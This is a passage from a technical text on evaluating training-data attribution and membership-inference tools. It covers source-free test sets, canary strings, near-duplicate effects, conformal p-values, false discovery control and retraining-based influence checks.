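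The documents that the coin flip left out of the training data are about as good as no-source inputs can be. They differ from the inserted documents only by chance, so a tool cannot score well by recognising a date or a style. To check that the documents weren't already in the training data, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of it for overlaps of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidate documents before training. They acknowledge that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain.

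Their results also bear on the argument about membership inference. Unlike the newspaper, they could compare their model with one trained on the same data without the inserted documents. Among the 4,832 pairs whose inserted document was added once and had passed the search for overlaps, the comparison caught just 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out ones. Groups of documents were much easier to detect. They estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. To use this in practice, a publisher would need suitable held-out partners and a very similar reference model.

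The held-out scientific papers also rose in average log-probability per token, by 0.042 compared with the original model, most likely because the new training data contained so many other scientific papers. Inserting a paper raised its average by 0.023 more than that of its held-out partner. Without held-out papers, anyone comparing the two models could have mistaken the general rise for evidence that a particular paper was in the training set.

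Testers who can't afford a training run can use existing models of this kind. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of open language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first removed 7,540 documents from an ordinary collection of web text because these matched material they planned to insert. They trained one model in each pair on the remaining text and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, each inserted a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. The items inserted 0 times are no-source inputs for both models, and the rest are no-source inputs for the model trained only on web text.

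Hubble also includes pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other, with only one sentence from each pair in the training data. The other sentence is a demanding test input because the training data contains a close paraphrase of it but not its exact wording.

### Random strings drawn before publication

A publisher can't control anyone's training run, but can add something random to an article before putting it online. Zhang and colleagues suggest a nine-digit number. If a model later predicts that number better than almost all the others the publisher might have drawn, the model probably trained on it.

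Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of possible strings. The publisher draws $x$ uniformly from $\mathcal X$, and later sorts all of $\mathcal X$ by the model's loss, lowest first. The publisher claims that the model trained on $x$ if it ranks $k$-th or better. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the draw was independent of the training data and the training, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}.$$

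This is because at most $k$ strings can hold the first $k$ places in the ranking of a model that did not train on $x$. Since the publisher drew $x$ at random and the draw had no effect on the model, the chance that $x$ is one of those strings is at most $k/|\mathcal X|$. The same limit applies to every such model, so we know without retraining that it also applies on average over all the models that training might have produced.

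There are $10^9$ nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros. If the publisher sets $k=1{,}000$ in advance, the false positive rate is at most

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If computing a billion losses would take too much compute, the publisher can compare $x$ with a random sample of other numbers, but this weakens the claim. If $x$ has a lower loss than all of 9,999 randomly drawn alternatives, the false positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 alternatives. Even at that rate, a publisher who tests 1,000 articles, each with its own number, has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least one false alarm.

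The number must not affect anything else on the web. If it appears in the headline, other sites may copy it, and a model could learn it from them without training on the article. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a random-looking string in the page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. People also won't write reviews of a hidden string, as they might of a real article.

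The bound limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added various strings to dialogues in a model's training data. Strings of random tokens left a significant trace only when the dialogue appeared 16 times, while rare tokens were easier to detect. A publisher whose test finds nothing has therefore learned little, especially if the article appeared on only one page.

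The useful strings for testing an attribution tool are the ones the publisher did not draw. An exact search should return nothing for a long random string that never went online. An embedding search given the article with a different number will almost certainly return the original article. That result is right as a claim that the texts are similar, but wrong as a claim that the new number was in the training set. Random strings are good for catching a tool that cannot abstain at all, but a tool that passes may still fail on ordinary prose.

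### Deleting a passage does not always remove its source

Zhang and colleagues also accept getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage as proof that it trained on that passage. They assume that a model would hardly ever produce such a passage otherwise. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related assumption by deleting passages from the training data and training again.

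Researchers trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the passages where the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages this way. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the test. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

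Near-duplicates explain most of this. One of the passages came from a genealogy site's page about the surname McSweeney. The site has an almost identical page for Ragsdale, and presumably for many other surnames, so a model can learn the template from those pages and take the name from the prompt. Liu and colleagues picked a few of these passages at random, searched the training data for near-duplicates, and found them every time.

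They also tried a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The retrained model then completed only about 1% of the passages, and most of those followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. But the stricter filter removed 31% of the training data, whereas deleting exact copies had removed about 0.05%.

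Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-copy version of the experiment in 2025 with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model and 210 billion tokens. They picked 1,000 passages that an existing model had memorised and kept every exact copy out of the new model's training data. The new model completed 74.4% of them according to the paper's main text, or "above 60%" according to its appendix. Many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many versions with a different name or year, so the rate for distinctive prose could be much lower.

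These experiments make it hard to say what "not in the training set" means. Liu and colleagues use a common kind of definition, under which a text is in the training set if at least one run of $n$ tokens from the text also appears there. With $n=50$, the McSweeney passage is absent after the deletion, even though nearly all of its wording remains in the training set. But with $n=5$, most of the new human sentences that Barmina and colleagues tested would count as present, leaving the tester with hardly any no-source inputs.

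No choice of $n$ is safe against deliberate evasion. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article, and produced up to 2,000 altered copies of each, replacing tokens with random ones in some copies and switching the case of letters in others. The copies shared no long runs of tokens with the original, but after a little training on them, several models could complete the original almost perfectly. One model with only 0.5 billion parameters did so when every second token in the copies was random.

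The correct score for a tool on such inputs depends on what the tool claims. Suppose a tool receives the McSweeney passage, which the retrained model produced, and names the Ragsdale page. The tool is wrong if it claims that the passage itself was in the training set, because the exact passage has no source there. But if it claims influence, the Ragsdale page may well be one of the right answers, and a tester who had labelled the passage "no source" for every purpose could mark a correct answer as wrong.

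### How much near-copies matter

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested whether a membership test flags an item that is absent from the training data when a near-copy is present. They found 200 groups of closely related news articles, such as versions of the same agency report printed by many newspapers, and trained many versions of a language model on different selections of the articles. They set the test's threshold to flag 1% of absent articles when no near-copy was in the training data. When a near-copy was present, the test flagged 99.7% of absent articles.

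That figure comes from setting a separate threshold for each article. With one threshold for all articles, the rate was 61%, which is still far too high. The rate for control articles without near-copies stayed at 1% to 2%. For absent articles whose meaning was present only in different words, the rate was much lower, at 10% with a threshold meant to give 5%.

The overall error rate therefore depends on how many test inputs have a near-copy in the training data. If that share is $\pi$, then

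$$\mathrm{FPR}=(1-\pi)\,a+\pi\,b,$$

where $a$ is the rate for inputs without near-copies and $b$ the rate for inputs with them. With $a=1\%$ and $b=99.7\%$, a test set in which one input in five has a near-copy gives a rate of 20.7%, while a test set with none gives 1%. Two testers could honestly report either number for the same method.

Removing near-duplicates from the training data did not solve the problem. The researchers removed those with a similarity above 0.8, measured by shared five-token runs, and trained again. The more loosely related articles that remained still caused false positives for 92% to 99% of absent articles, at a threshold meant to give 5%. These models were fine-tuned on news, and a single article left a very strong trace in them. Banaei and colleagues found a far weaker trace in pretraining, so near-copies may cause fewer false positives there.

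The same problem occurs with image classifiers. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that membership tests often flagged pictures that merely resembled a training picture. It argues that anyone who accuses someone of training on a particular picture should measure the test's error rate on other pictures of the same kind. For example, an error rate measured on photographs of white Americans is no use if the picture shows a member of an Amazonian tribe.

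### FakeWiki and its anti-documents

If a fact is invented, a tester knows exactly which documents contain it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used this idea to build FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and objects that don't exist. Three language models wrote the articles. The researchers removed near-duplicates, then had a language model discard titles that seemed to refer to something real. They further trained nine open language models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the collection and asked each model five short questions per article. The attribution method's task is to rank the articles by how likely they are to support a model's answer.

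Each article also has several variants. Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording, so a method that finds a paraphrase instead of the original still gets credit. Anti-documents keep the topic, the name, the style and much of the wording, but drop or change the facts that answer the questions. For example, if an invented article says that a lighthouse keeper named Orla Venn died in 1893, its anti-document would still describe Orla Venn and the lighthouse, but would give another year or none. A search by topic will rank the anti-document highly, although it doesn't support the answer.

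Anti-documents are excellent wrong answers for testing claims of support, but they are less clear-cut for the other claims. Li and colleagues say that they trained the models on the articles and their variants, which appears to include the anti-documents. If so, an anti-document was in the training set and may have influenced how the model writes about Orla Venn.

The main measure is Recall@10, the share of answers for which an original article or an acceptable variant appears among the first ten results. The best ordinary search method scored 37.3% on average, and a ranking model the researchers trained for the purpose scored 52.2%. On questions they reworded to be indirect, the two scored 12.0% and 17.7%.

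Every question in FakeWiki has a source in the pool, so these figures don't measure whether a method can abstain. Recall@10 even discourages abstaining, because returning ten wrong articles scores the same as returning nothing, and ten guesses might include the right one. The researchers set aside a fifth of the articles, but only to avoid training their ranking model on them. The language models still trained on those articles, which also stayed in the pool.

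A test in which the right answer is always among the candidates is called closed-set, and one in which it may be missing is called open-set. Rezaei and Liu cite studies of both kinds, in which forensic examiners tried to match ammunition to the gun that had fired it. The false positive rate was 0.02% in the closed-set study and 1.5%, or 75 times as high, in a similar open-set study.

### Withholding articles from the model or from the index

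FakeWiki needs only a modest change to become an open-set test. The tester can withhold some articles from the index, the model's training data, or both. The right answer depends on which of these the tester chooses.

| Where the article is | Right result if the claim is support | Right result if the claim is influence |
|---|---|---|
| Model and index | Name the article | Name the article |
| Model only | No source found | No source found in this index |
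| Index only | Name the article only if it backs up the answer | Do not name the article |
| Neither | No source found | No source found in this index |

**Withholding from the index** tests whether a tool can detect that its search has failed. The model learned from an article that Orla Venn died in 1893 and gives that year, but the tester has removed the article from the search candidates. The tester also has to remove its paraphrases and any other variant that gives the year. The anti-document can stay as a decoy. The tester should also check that the model got the year right, since a wrong answer might have no supporting article even in the full collection.

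**Withholding the article from the model** tests whether a tool can distinguish a matching document from a cause. The model has never read about Orla Venn, so it has to guess. If it guesses 1893 by luck, the article supports the answer but cannot have influenced it. A tool that compares only texts cannot make this distinction, because it receives the same question and answer whether or not the model read the article. It must return the same result in both cases, so its claim about influence is wrong in one of them.

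The tester can make this fairer by randomly splitting the articles into two halves and training one copy of the model on each. Each article is then in one copy's training set but not the other's, so an article that is unusually easy to match affects both sides equally. Leaving the anti-documents out of both training sets is best, because naming one as an influence is then certainly a mistake. "No source found" still means only that no source was found among the invented articles. The guess of 1893 may come partly from real biographies of lighthouse keepers in the model's earlier training, which an index of invented articles can't reveal.

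Invented documents can also stop being source-free once somebody posts them online, because crawlers can pick them up and a model released a year later may have trained on them. The filter for real-sounding titles isn't perfect either, because a language model may not recognise an obscure village or a little-known engineer.

### A recipe for a test set

1. Write down the claim, the model version, the index and what counts as the same item. For a picture, decide whether a crop or a mirror image counts. For text, choose the length of overlap that makes two passages the same.

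2. Collect candidates of the kind that people will really submit. If it is possible to decide at random which items go into the training data or the index, do that, because it removes differences in date, topic and style. Otherwise, prefer items created after the model's release to items created after its stated cutoff.

3. Include both far and near negatives. A far negative is a no-source input with no close relative in the index, such as a photograph of the tester's own kitchen drawer. A near negative has close relatives but no source under the claim, such as a new photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a new report on an old news story, or a question whose only remaining match is an anti-document. Report the two groups separately, since their proportions can change the overall result enormously.

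4. Search for duplicates. Before searching text, make the case, spacing and punctuation uniform, so that trivial changes don't hide a copy. Look for long exact overlaps first, then for texts that share many short runs of words. For pictures, search for crops, resized copies and mirror images.

5. Search for paraphrases with an embedding search, and have a person read the closest results. Do not use the tool under test for this. If the tester throws out every input for which that tool finds a high-scoring match, the hardest cases disappear and the tool looks better than it is. Remove an input only if the person finds a source under the definition from step 1, and move it to the near negatives if the person finds only a relative.

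6. Record how absence was established for each item, before running the tool. Keep some items aside if others will serve to set the tool's threshold.

An invented entry in such a log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Photograph of Whitby harbour, original file kept by the photographer |
| Claim | This photograph, or a crop of it, was in the training set |
| Model and index | Image generator, version 2, weights published 12 January 2026; index of its full training set |
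| Reason for absence | Photographer took the picture on 3 March 2026 |
| Group | Near negative, because many people have photographed the harbour from the same spot |
| Searches | Exact copy: none. Crops and mirror images: none. Embedding search: 20 nearest pictures viewed, all different photographs |
| Claims it cannot test | Resemblance, because several of the 20 look very similar; influence, because the model did not make the picture |
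| Remaining doubt | None about the file; camera date checked against the photographer's other pictures from that day |

The entry for a news article or a deleted passage would list more under "remaining doubt". Banaei and colleagues could write "no overlap of 40 words or more", for example, but not "no paraphrase". If someone later finds a copy of an item in the training set, the tester can use the log to correct the label and recalculate the results.

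## Setting the point at which a tool should answer "no source found"

A tester runs the tool on inputs that have no source and records the best match score for each. These scores form the null distribution, which shows how good the best match can be when no source exists. For a new input, the tool should name a source only if its best score would be unusually good in this distribution. Scores from random pairs should not be used instead, because the tool picks the best match from the whole index, which will usually score better than a random pair.

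### From a score to a p-value

Let $M_1,\dots,M_n$ be the best scores for $n$ no-source inputs, the calibration scores, and let $M$ be the best score for a new input. The conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: M_i\ge M\}}{n+1},$$

where # stands for "the number of".

Suppose a tester has run a tool on 999 no-source photographs and recorded the best match score for each as a calibration score. The best match for a new photograph scores 0.91. If 4 of the 999 calibration scores are at least 0.91, then $p=(1+4)/(999+1)=0.005$. A tool that names a source only when $p$ is at most 0.01 would name one here. If 30 were that high, $p$ would be 0.031 and the tool would abstain.

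This works for a null distribution of any shape, but it assumes that a new input without a source is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. For example, if the new photograph were picked at random from 1,000 no-source photographs, its score would be equally likely to take any rank from first to thousandth, so it would be among the top five with probability 5 in 1,000. In general, a no-source input gets a p-value of $t$ or less with probability at most $t$. A cut-off of 0.01 therefore keeps the expected false match rate at or below 1%.

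The added 1s count the new input itself. Without them, a picture whose score beat all 999 calibration scores would get a p-value of 0, which no finite test can justify. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a tester with 99 calibration inputs cannot get one below 0.01.

A p-value of 0.005 means that a picture with no source would match this well at most 0.5% of the time, not that there is a 0.5% chance that this picture has no source. It supports only the kind of source claim, such as presence, that is false for the calibration inputs.

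### When the calibration set misleads

A tester who calibrates on pictures of kitchen drawers and then runs the tool on pictures of the Eiffel Tower violates the exchangeability assumption. Even when the calibration pictures are representative, false-match rates can differ widely between kinds of picture. Suppose that a tenth of the calibration pictures are sunsets, and that at the chosen threshold the tool gives false matches for 8% of the sunsets and 0.2% of everything else. The overall rate is about 1%, as intended, but sunsets get false matches 40 times as often as other pictures. The tester can fix this by keeping a separate null distribution for each kind of input, if there are enough inputs of each kind.

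Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that testers might collect. A tester whose set happens to contain low scores will get too many false matches for as long as they use it. With 99 calibration inputs and a cut-off of 0.01, the tool names a source only if the new score exceeds all 99. The true false match rate is then above 2% if none of the 99 scores falls in the top 2% of the null distribution, which has probability $0.98^{99}$, or about 13.5%. With 999 inputs, the chance of a rate above 2% is only about 0.5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of testers, such as 90%, but these sometimes detect less.

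### Testing many inputs at once

If a picture agency checks 1,000 pictures that have no source, a cut-off of 0.01 will produce about ten false matches. The usual correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the tool's named sources that are wrong. The false match rate is instead a share of the inputs that have no source. To keep the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ for $m$ inputs, the tester takes three steps.

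1. Compute a p-value for every input and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$.
3. Name sources for those $k$ inputs and abstain on the rest.

With 1,000 pictures and $\alpha=5\%$, the agency could name 40 sources if the 40th smallest p-value were at most $0.05\times 40/1{,}000=0.002$ and no later p-value in the ranking met its own limit. A p-value that small requires at least 499 calibration inputs. If only one picture had a source, naming a source for that picture alone would require a p-value of at most 0.00005, and therefore at least 19,999 calibration inputs.

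*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values come out too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average, but some other methods don't. One of these is Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether any of the inputs has a source. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a version meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20.5% of the time.

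The false discovery rate is an average, so a particular list of 40 sources may contain more than two mistakes. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives bounds on the share of mistakes in the specific list a tester has.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to claims of presence. It scores how familiar a model is with each text it may have trained on, computes conformal p-values using texts known to be absent from the training data, and selects the texts to report with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for image classifiers, with an extra adjustment for the dependence between p-values.

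When Liu and colleagues allowed 10% of the reported texts to be wrong, their method found only 0.5% to 5.9% of the training texts, depending on the model and the measure of familiarity. When they allowed half to be wrong, it could find 86% for one model, GPT-NeoX-20B. They argue that controlling errors over a list is feasible where proof about a single text is not. Calibration still requires absent texts that are comparable with the disputed ones. J.K. Rowling's publisher, for example, would have no equally famous novels that were absent from the training data, however many books it published.

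### Why a threshold expires

The best score among irrelevant items tends to rise as an index grows, so a threshold that was once right may become too low. Suppose that 1% of no-source inputs pass the threshold and the index then grows to ten times its size. If the new items score independently of the old ones and in the same way, the larger index behaves like ten indexes of the original size. The probability that an input stays below the threshold in all ten is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, so 9.6% of no-source inputs now pass.

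| Size of the index compared with the original | No-source inputs that pass the old threshold | Pass rate a new threshold needs in the original index to restore 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.010% |

Real indexes won't follow the table exactly. The rate hardly changes if the new items are near-copies of old ones, and it may rise faster than the table shows if a tool that people use mostly for landscapes adds an archive of landscapes.

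Raising the threshold as the index grows restores the false match rate, but each increase also makes the tool miss some real sources, unless real copies score far above everything else. A cropped picture gets the same score against its original whether the index holds a million other pictures or a billion, so a higher threshold can exclude a match that the tool would previously have reported.

The tester should therefore rerun the calibration inputs after every update of the index, and after any change to the embedding or to how the tool splits documents. The formula for $p$ stays the same, and the new calibration scores reflect the larger index. Before each run, it is worth searching the new items for the calibration inputs, because a tool that collects web pages may have picked them up.

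### The E-value in biology

Biologists have long had to search growing databases. Their program BLAST compares a DNA or protein sequence with a database and gives each hit an E-value, which is the number of hits at least this good that chance alone would produce in a search of this size. Korf, in *Local Alignment Statistics*, writes the formula as

$$E=Kmn\,e^{-\lambda S},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two sequences being compared. In a database search, $n$ is in effect the total length of the database. $S$ is the score of the hit, and $K$ and $\lambda$ are constants.

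*The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a tutorial from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), explains why the formula makes sense. Doubling either length doubles the number of places where a chance hit could occur. The exponential appears because a hit that scores $2x$ has to score $x$ twice in a row.

If the database grows tenfold, a hit with an E-value of 0.01 will have an E-value of 0.1. The probability of at least one hit scoring that well by chance is $1-e^{-E}$, so it rises from about 1% to about 9.5%, almost exactly the drift in the table. A BLAST user can see the larger E-value, but someone using a fixed similarity threshold gets no sign that a false match has become more likely.

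The formula would be unreliable for text because it assumes that the letters in a sequence are independent of one another. Korf doubts this assumption even in biology, because genomes and proteins contain many repeats. Text also contains many repeats, and OLMoTrace's phrase scores, which are based on the same assumption, make stock phrases look far rarer than they are.

Counting high-scoring items would work better. NCBI notes that "chance" can mean a comparison of real but unrelated sequences, and the equivalent here is searching with inputs that have no source. If 1,000 such inputs bring up a total of 50 items that score at least 0.9, the E-value at that score is 0.05. In an index ten times as large with the same mixture of items, the E-value would be about 0.5. Nobody seems to have published E-values for a search of training data, although the counting is easy for anyone who has a calibration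 set.

### Planting items known to be false

Researchers who identify proteins can estimate their errors without any no-source inputs. They break proteins into pieces called peptides, measure each piece with a mass spectrometer, and use software to find the peptide in a database that best fits each measurement. The best fit can easily be wrong, so in a target-decoy search they add decoys to the database, usually by reversing or shuffling the sequences of real proteins. They know that any match to a decoy is a mistake.

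Suppose the database contains as many decoys as real proteins, and the search returns 1,000 matches to real peptides and 20 to decoys above some score. If a wrong match is equally likely to be to either kind, about 20 of the 1,000 matches to real peptides are wrong, so the estimated error rate is 2%. *Identification of alternative splice variants in Aspergillus flavus* uses a different formula for combined databases, $2N_d/(N_t+N_d)$, where $N_t$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of matches to real peptides and decoys. This gives 3.9% because it counts the decoys among the results. Researchers raise the minimum score until the estimate is low enough, typically between 1% and 5% according to *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics*. As long as they add decoys whenever they add proteins, the estimate adjusts as the database grows.

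The error estimate depends on wrong matches being equally likely to hit real items and decoys, an assumption that *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* states. Good decoys are hard to make even for proteins. *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases* describes a newer method that preserves the repeats in real proteins, and Jeong, Kim and Bandeira (2012), in *False discovery rates in spectral identification*, found surprisingly little consensus on how to use decoys without bias.

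Reversed text would make useless decoys for an attribution tool. An exact search would hardly ever match a backwards paragraph, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the tool made no mistakes. Much better decoys would be real documents that narrowly missed being in the training data, such as those that Banaei and colleagues left out by coin flip. A tester could add them to the index with an equal number of documents that the model did train on. If the tool then named 170 trained documents and 30 left-out ones as sources, about 30 of the 170 (18%) would probably be wrong as well.

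This should work for a tool that only compares content. A tool that uses influence scores may be more likely to return one kind of document by mistake than the other, because training on a document changes its gradient.

Nobody seems to have published a target-decoy search on training data. The closest method, from *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), generates synthetic variants, called knockoffs, of each text being checked. It then compares the size of the model's gradient on the original with the average size on the knockoffs. If the model never trained on the original, its gradient size there should be typical of the knockoffs. The method tests whether the model trained on one given text at a time and doesn't search the training data.

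Liu and colleagues found that the knockoff method sometimes exceeded its target error rate. In a test on Wikipedia articles with the language model Pythia-1.4B, 13.1% of the texts it reported were wrong at a target of 5%, compared with 4.9% for their own method. The knockoff method probably missed its target because a machine-made variant differs from a human original in ways unrelated to training, so the two aren't interchangeable even when the model was trained on neither.

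### Dividing by the score of human writing

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, also use writing from outside the training data as a baseline. They ask which of a language model's outputs resemble nothing in its training data, and in October 2025 they called this property "un-attributability". The 2026 version of the paper describes three stages.

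1. **Retrieval.** They cut the pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open language models, into overlapping passages of 512 tokens. For each output, an embedding search finds the 100 most similar passages.
2. **Reranking.** They cut the output and those passages into shorter pieces, from 50 to 500 tokens long. A slower model compares the pieces token by token and finds the closest match for each piece of the output.
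3. **Calibration.** They put human-written text from outside the pretraining data through the same two stages, then divide each score for the output by the median human score for pieces of the same length.

A calibrated score of 1 means a piece is as close to the training data as a typical piece of human writing that the model never saw. A piece with a lower score counts as more novel. Davydov and colleagues added the calibration because even human text absent from the corpus had systematic similarities to the corpus, which varied with the text's length.

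For open-ended writing, the human texts were 1,210 long documents from Reddit and collections of scientific papers. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of these documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Without such an opening, both stayed closer to their training data, especially in short pieces. Answers to school mathematics problems were closer to the training data than rewritten texts or answers to general questions were. Output from the smaller SmolLM2 models scored as more novel than output from the larger ones, and instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses) increased novelty further.

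These comparisons between groups are informative, but a single output being less similar than human writing is not good evidence that it is novel. The median is also a poor threshold, because half of the human pieces score above it. A tool that named a source whenever the calibrated score exceeded 1 would do so for about half of new human writing. To get a false match rate of 1%, a tester would need to set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the human texts exceed.

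Small changes in wording can also move an answer across the threshold. Two SmolLM2 models used the same two calculations and nearly the same words to solve a problem about a slow car, but one answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. By the premise, the first answer is less novel than human writing and the second is more novel.

In a third SmolLM2 example, the prompt asked how many people are in the model's family. The instruction-tuned model produced a stock apology that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, which scored 0.52 and so counts as quite novel. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour comes from instruction tuning, whose data is not in the index. The same gap weakens their finding that instruction tuning increases novelty, since some of the apparently new answers may closely follow examples from the tuning data. The untuned model's output, "I have no comment",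 scored 4.18, presumably because so many people have written that sentence, so a high score can simply reflect how common a sentence is.

The choice of human text can also change the results. When Davydov and colleagues used a different set of human answers for one benchmark, most of their conclusions held, but two of the instruction-tuned models swapped ranks. A human labeller who didn't know which model had written which answer agreed with the scores on 83% of 149 pairs. But the labeller judged which answer seemed more novel or creative, and couldn't know whether either had a source.

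Davydov and colleagues say that their scores are for comparing groups of texts and don't support claims about provenance or copyright. A tester could still build an abstention rule from their method. The tester would keep the retrieval and reranking, add the tuning data to the index, and replace the division with a conformal p-value. With one best score for each of the 1,210 human documents, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/1,211, or about 0.0008.

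### Abstention on rewritten text

A rule that abstains correctly on ordinary inputs may fail when somebody has rewritten them. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this for a different kind of source, the language model that wrote a text. The classifier attributed passages about financial risk to one of seven language models or a human author. A conformal rule, calibrated on texts with known authors, kept every label that fitted a passage well enough, with the cutoff set to include the right label about 95% of the time. The tool named a source if exactly one label remained and abstained if several or none did.

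| Version of the passage | Tool named one source | Named the wrong source | Share of named sources that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 0.4% | under 1% |
| Translated and translated back | 72.7% | 0.4% | under 1% |
| Paraphrased | 5.8% | 0.3% | about 5% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 54.7% | 40.8% | about 75% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 4.5% | 0.3% | about 7% |

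After paraphrasing, the tool was confidently wrong on only 0.3% of all passages, because it answered hardly any of them. After the change of style, it was confidently wrong on 41% of passages, and on 86% of those from the worst-affected model.

The calibration texts were not exchangeable with any of the rewritten passages, so the guarantee covered none of them. The labels the classifier kept included the right one for only 5.5% of the paraphrased passages and 13.8% of the restyled ones, against a target of 95%. After paraphrasing, the classifier kept either no label or several, while after restyling it often kept a single wrong one. The conformal method doesn't determine which of these will happen, so a tester has to try each kind of rewriting that users are likely to submit.

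Armstrong also trained a classifier on rewritten passages. When the training included all four kinds of rewriting, the classifier identified the right model at least 99.3% of the time. When the training left out the change of style, accuracy on restyled passages was 83.4%. The classifier had to name a model every time, so these results don't show whether the extra training would also fix the abstention rule.

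A separate test used text from models that the classifier was not trained on, so none of its source labels was right. Armstrong used the AUROC to measure how well a score separated this text from text by known models. The AUROC is the probability that a random text from an unknown model is scored as more unfamiliar than a random text from a known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Armstrong left out each of the seven models in turn, the AUROC averaged 0.926 and ranged from 0.770 to 0.992. For five other models, it ranged from 0.971 to 0.993. These results are not directly comparable, because the classifier was trained on six models in the first test and seven in the second.

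AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how often a tool would abstain. For a rough estimate, suppose that scores for texts from known and unseen models follow two normal curves of equal width, and that the tester accepts wrongly abstaining on 5% of texts from known models. The tool would then abstain on about 66% of texts from an unseen model if its AUROC were 0.926, and on about 27% if it were 0.770.

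## Removing the named source to see whether the output changes

A match can score above a well-chosen threshold without having affected the output. To test a claim of influence, the tester has to find out what the model would have produced without the matched item. The direct way is a leave-one-out test, in which the tester removes the item from the training data, retrains the model, generates the output again under the same conditions, and compares the two outputs.

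*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this kind of retraining the "conceptual gold standard", but few people have the compute for it. Checking one named item takes one more training run, and establishing that an output has no source takes one run for every item in the training set. The GPT-2 model in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on computing influence scores faster, was trained on 232,585 passages, so checking them all would take 232,585 more runs.

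For two much larger models, *LoRIF* therefore uses the tail-patch score, which needs less compute. The researchers train the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked training examples and measure how much more probable the query becomes. On GPT-2, methods that scored well on this check generally also scored well on the linear datamodeling score, which requires retraining. But the check adds data instead of removing it. A close paraphrase of the query would probably make the query more probable even if the model had never read it before, so the check can't distinguish a source from a text that only resembles one.

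Retraining can also mislead, because two runs on the same data produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained a small network on data about concrete, leaving out one example at a time. In individual runs, the measured effects had almost no correlation with their predictions. When they averaged a very large number of runs, they found small effects that matched the predictions. In a 2024 experiment, Dai and Gifford made the runs more alike by using the same starting parameters and data order for all of them, and by replacing the removed image with a black one.

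### Switching off the models that saw an item

For their 2026 study, Dai and Gifford built image generators from which they could remove any item without retraining. Each generator is an ensemble of separate diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. Most of the ensembles in the study's 2024 version had 22 members, each trained on about half of the data. At every step, the ensemble averages its members' predictions. To remove an item, the researchers switch off every member that trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same prompt and random noise.

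Removing one item must not also remove another. Dai and Gifford ensure this by giving each item a different code of 0s and 1s, with the same number of 1s in every code. A 1 in the third position, for example, puts the item in the third model's training data. Here are example codes for four pictures and four models.

| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
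| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

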